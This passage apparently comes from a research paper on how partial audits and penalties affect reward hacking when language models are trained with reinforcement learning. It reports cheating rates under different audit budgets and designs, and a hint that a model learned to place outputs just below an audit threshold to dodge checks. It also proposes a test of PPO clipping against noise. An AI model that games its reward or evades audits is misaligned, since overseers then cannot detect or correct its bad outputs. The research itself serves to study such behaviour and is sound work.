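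Li and colleagues found that halving the audit budget from 20% to 10% without scaling the penalties raised late cheating from under 0.3% to over 40%. They also calculated, before or after each run, the total advantage that the starting model's cheats would get under the chosen audit design. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether cheating would die out in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that they had predicted in advance. Its size did not predict which designs would work best. A bias therefore seems to do little harm as long as training still discourages cheating on average, but a great deal of harm once it does not.

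The biased design works because it puts its audits in groups with few passing answers, where an uncaught cheat gains the most. In the programming environment, auditing individual answers at random with the same fixed penalty and a 33% audit budget left 45.6% to 55.8% of late outputs as cheats. The bias from PPO's clip, by contrast, is an unplanned side effect of settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

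Deliberately biasing which outputs are audited can also give the model something to exploit. Wang and colleagues audited only the outputs that the cheap reward model scored much higher than a second cheap reward model did, with a fine of 20 per unit. These runs had the highest win rate of any partial audit, 0.731, but they audited 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. There was also an excess of outputs just below the audit threshold, 3.7% (95% interval 0.1% to 7.5%), compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only a hint that the model learned to avoid the audits.

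A direct test would train with full checking and with 1% or 2% audits, using either one step per batch or several smaller steps that add up to the same size. It would leave advantages unnormalized and record the probability ratios of the audited outputs. If the clip is the main problem, the extra steps should weaken the effect of rare audits and leave full checking almost unchanged. If noise is the main problem, larger batches at the same audit rate should bring the results close to those of full checking, even with one step per batch.
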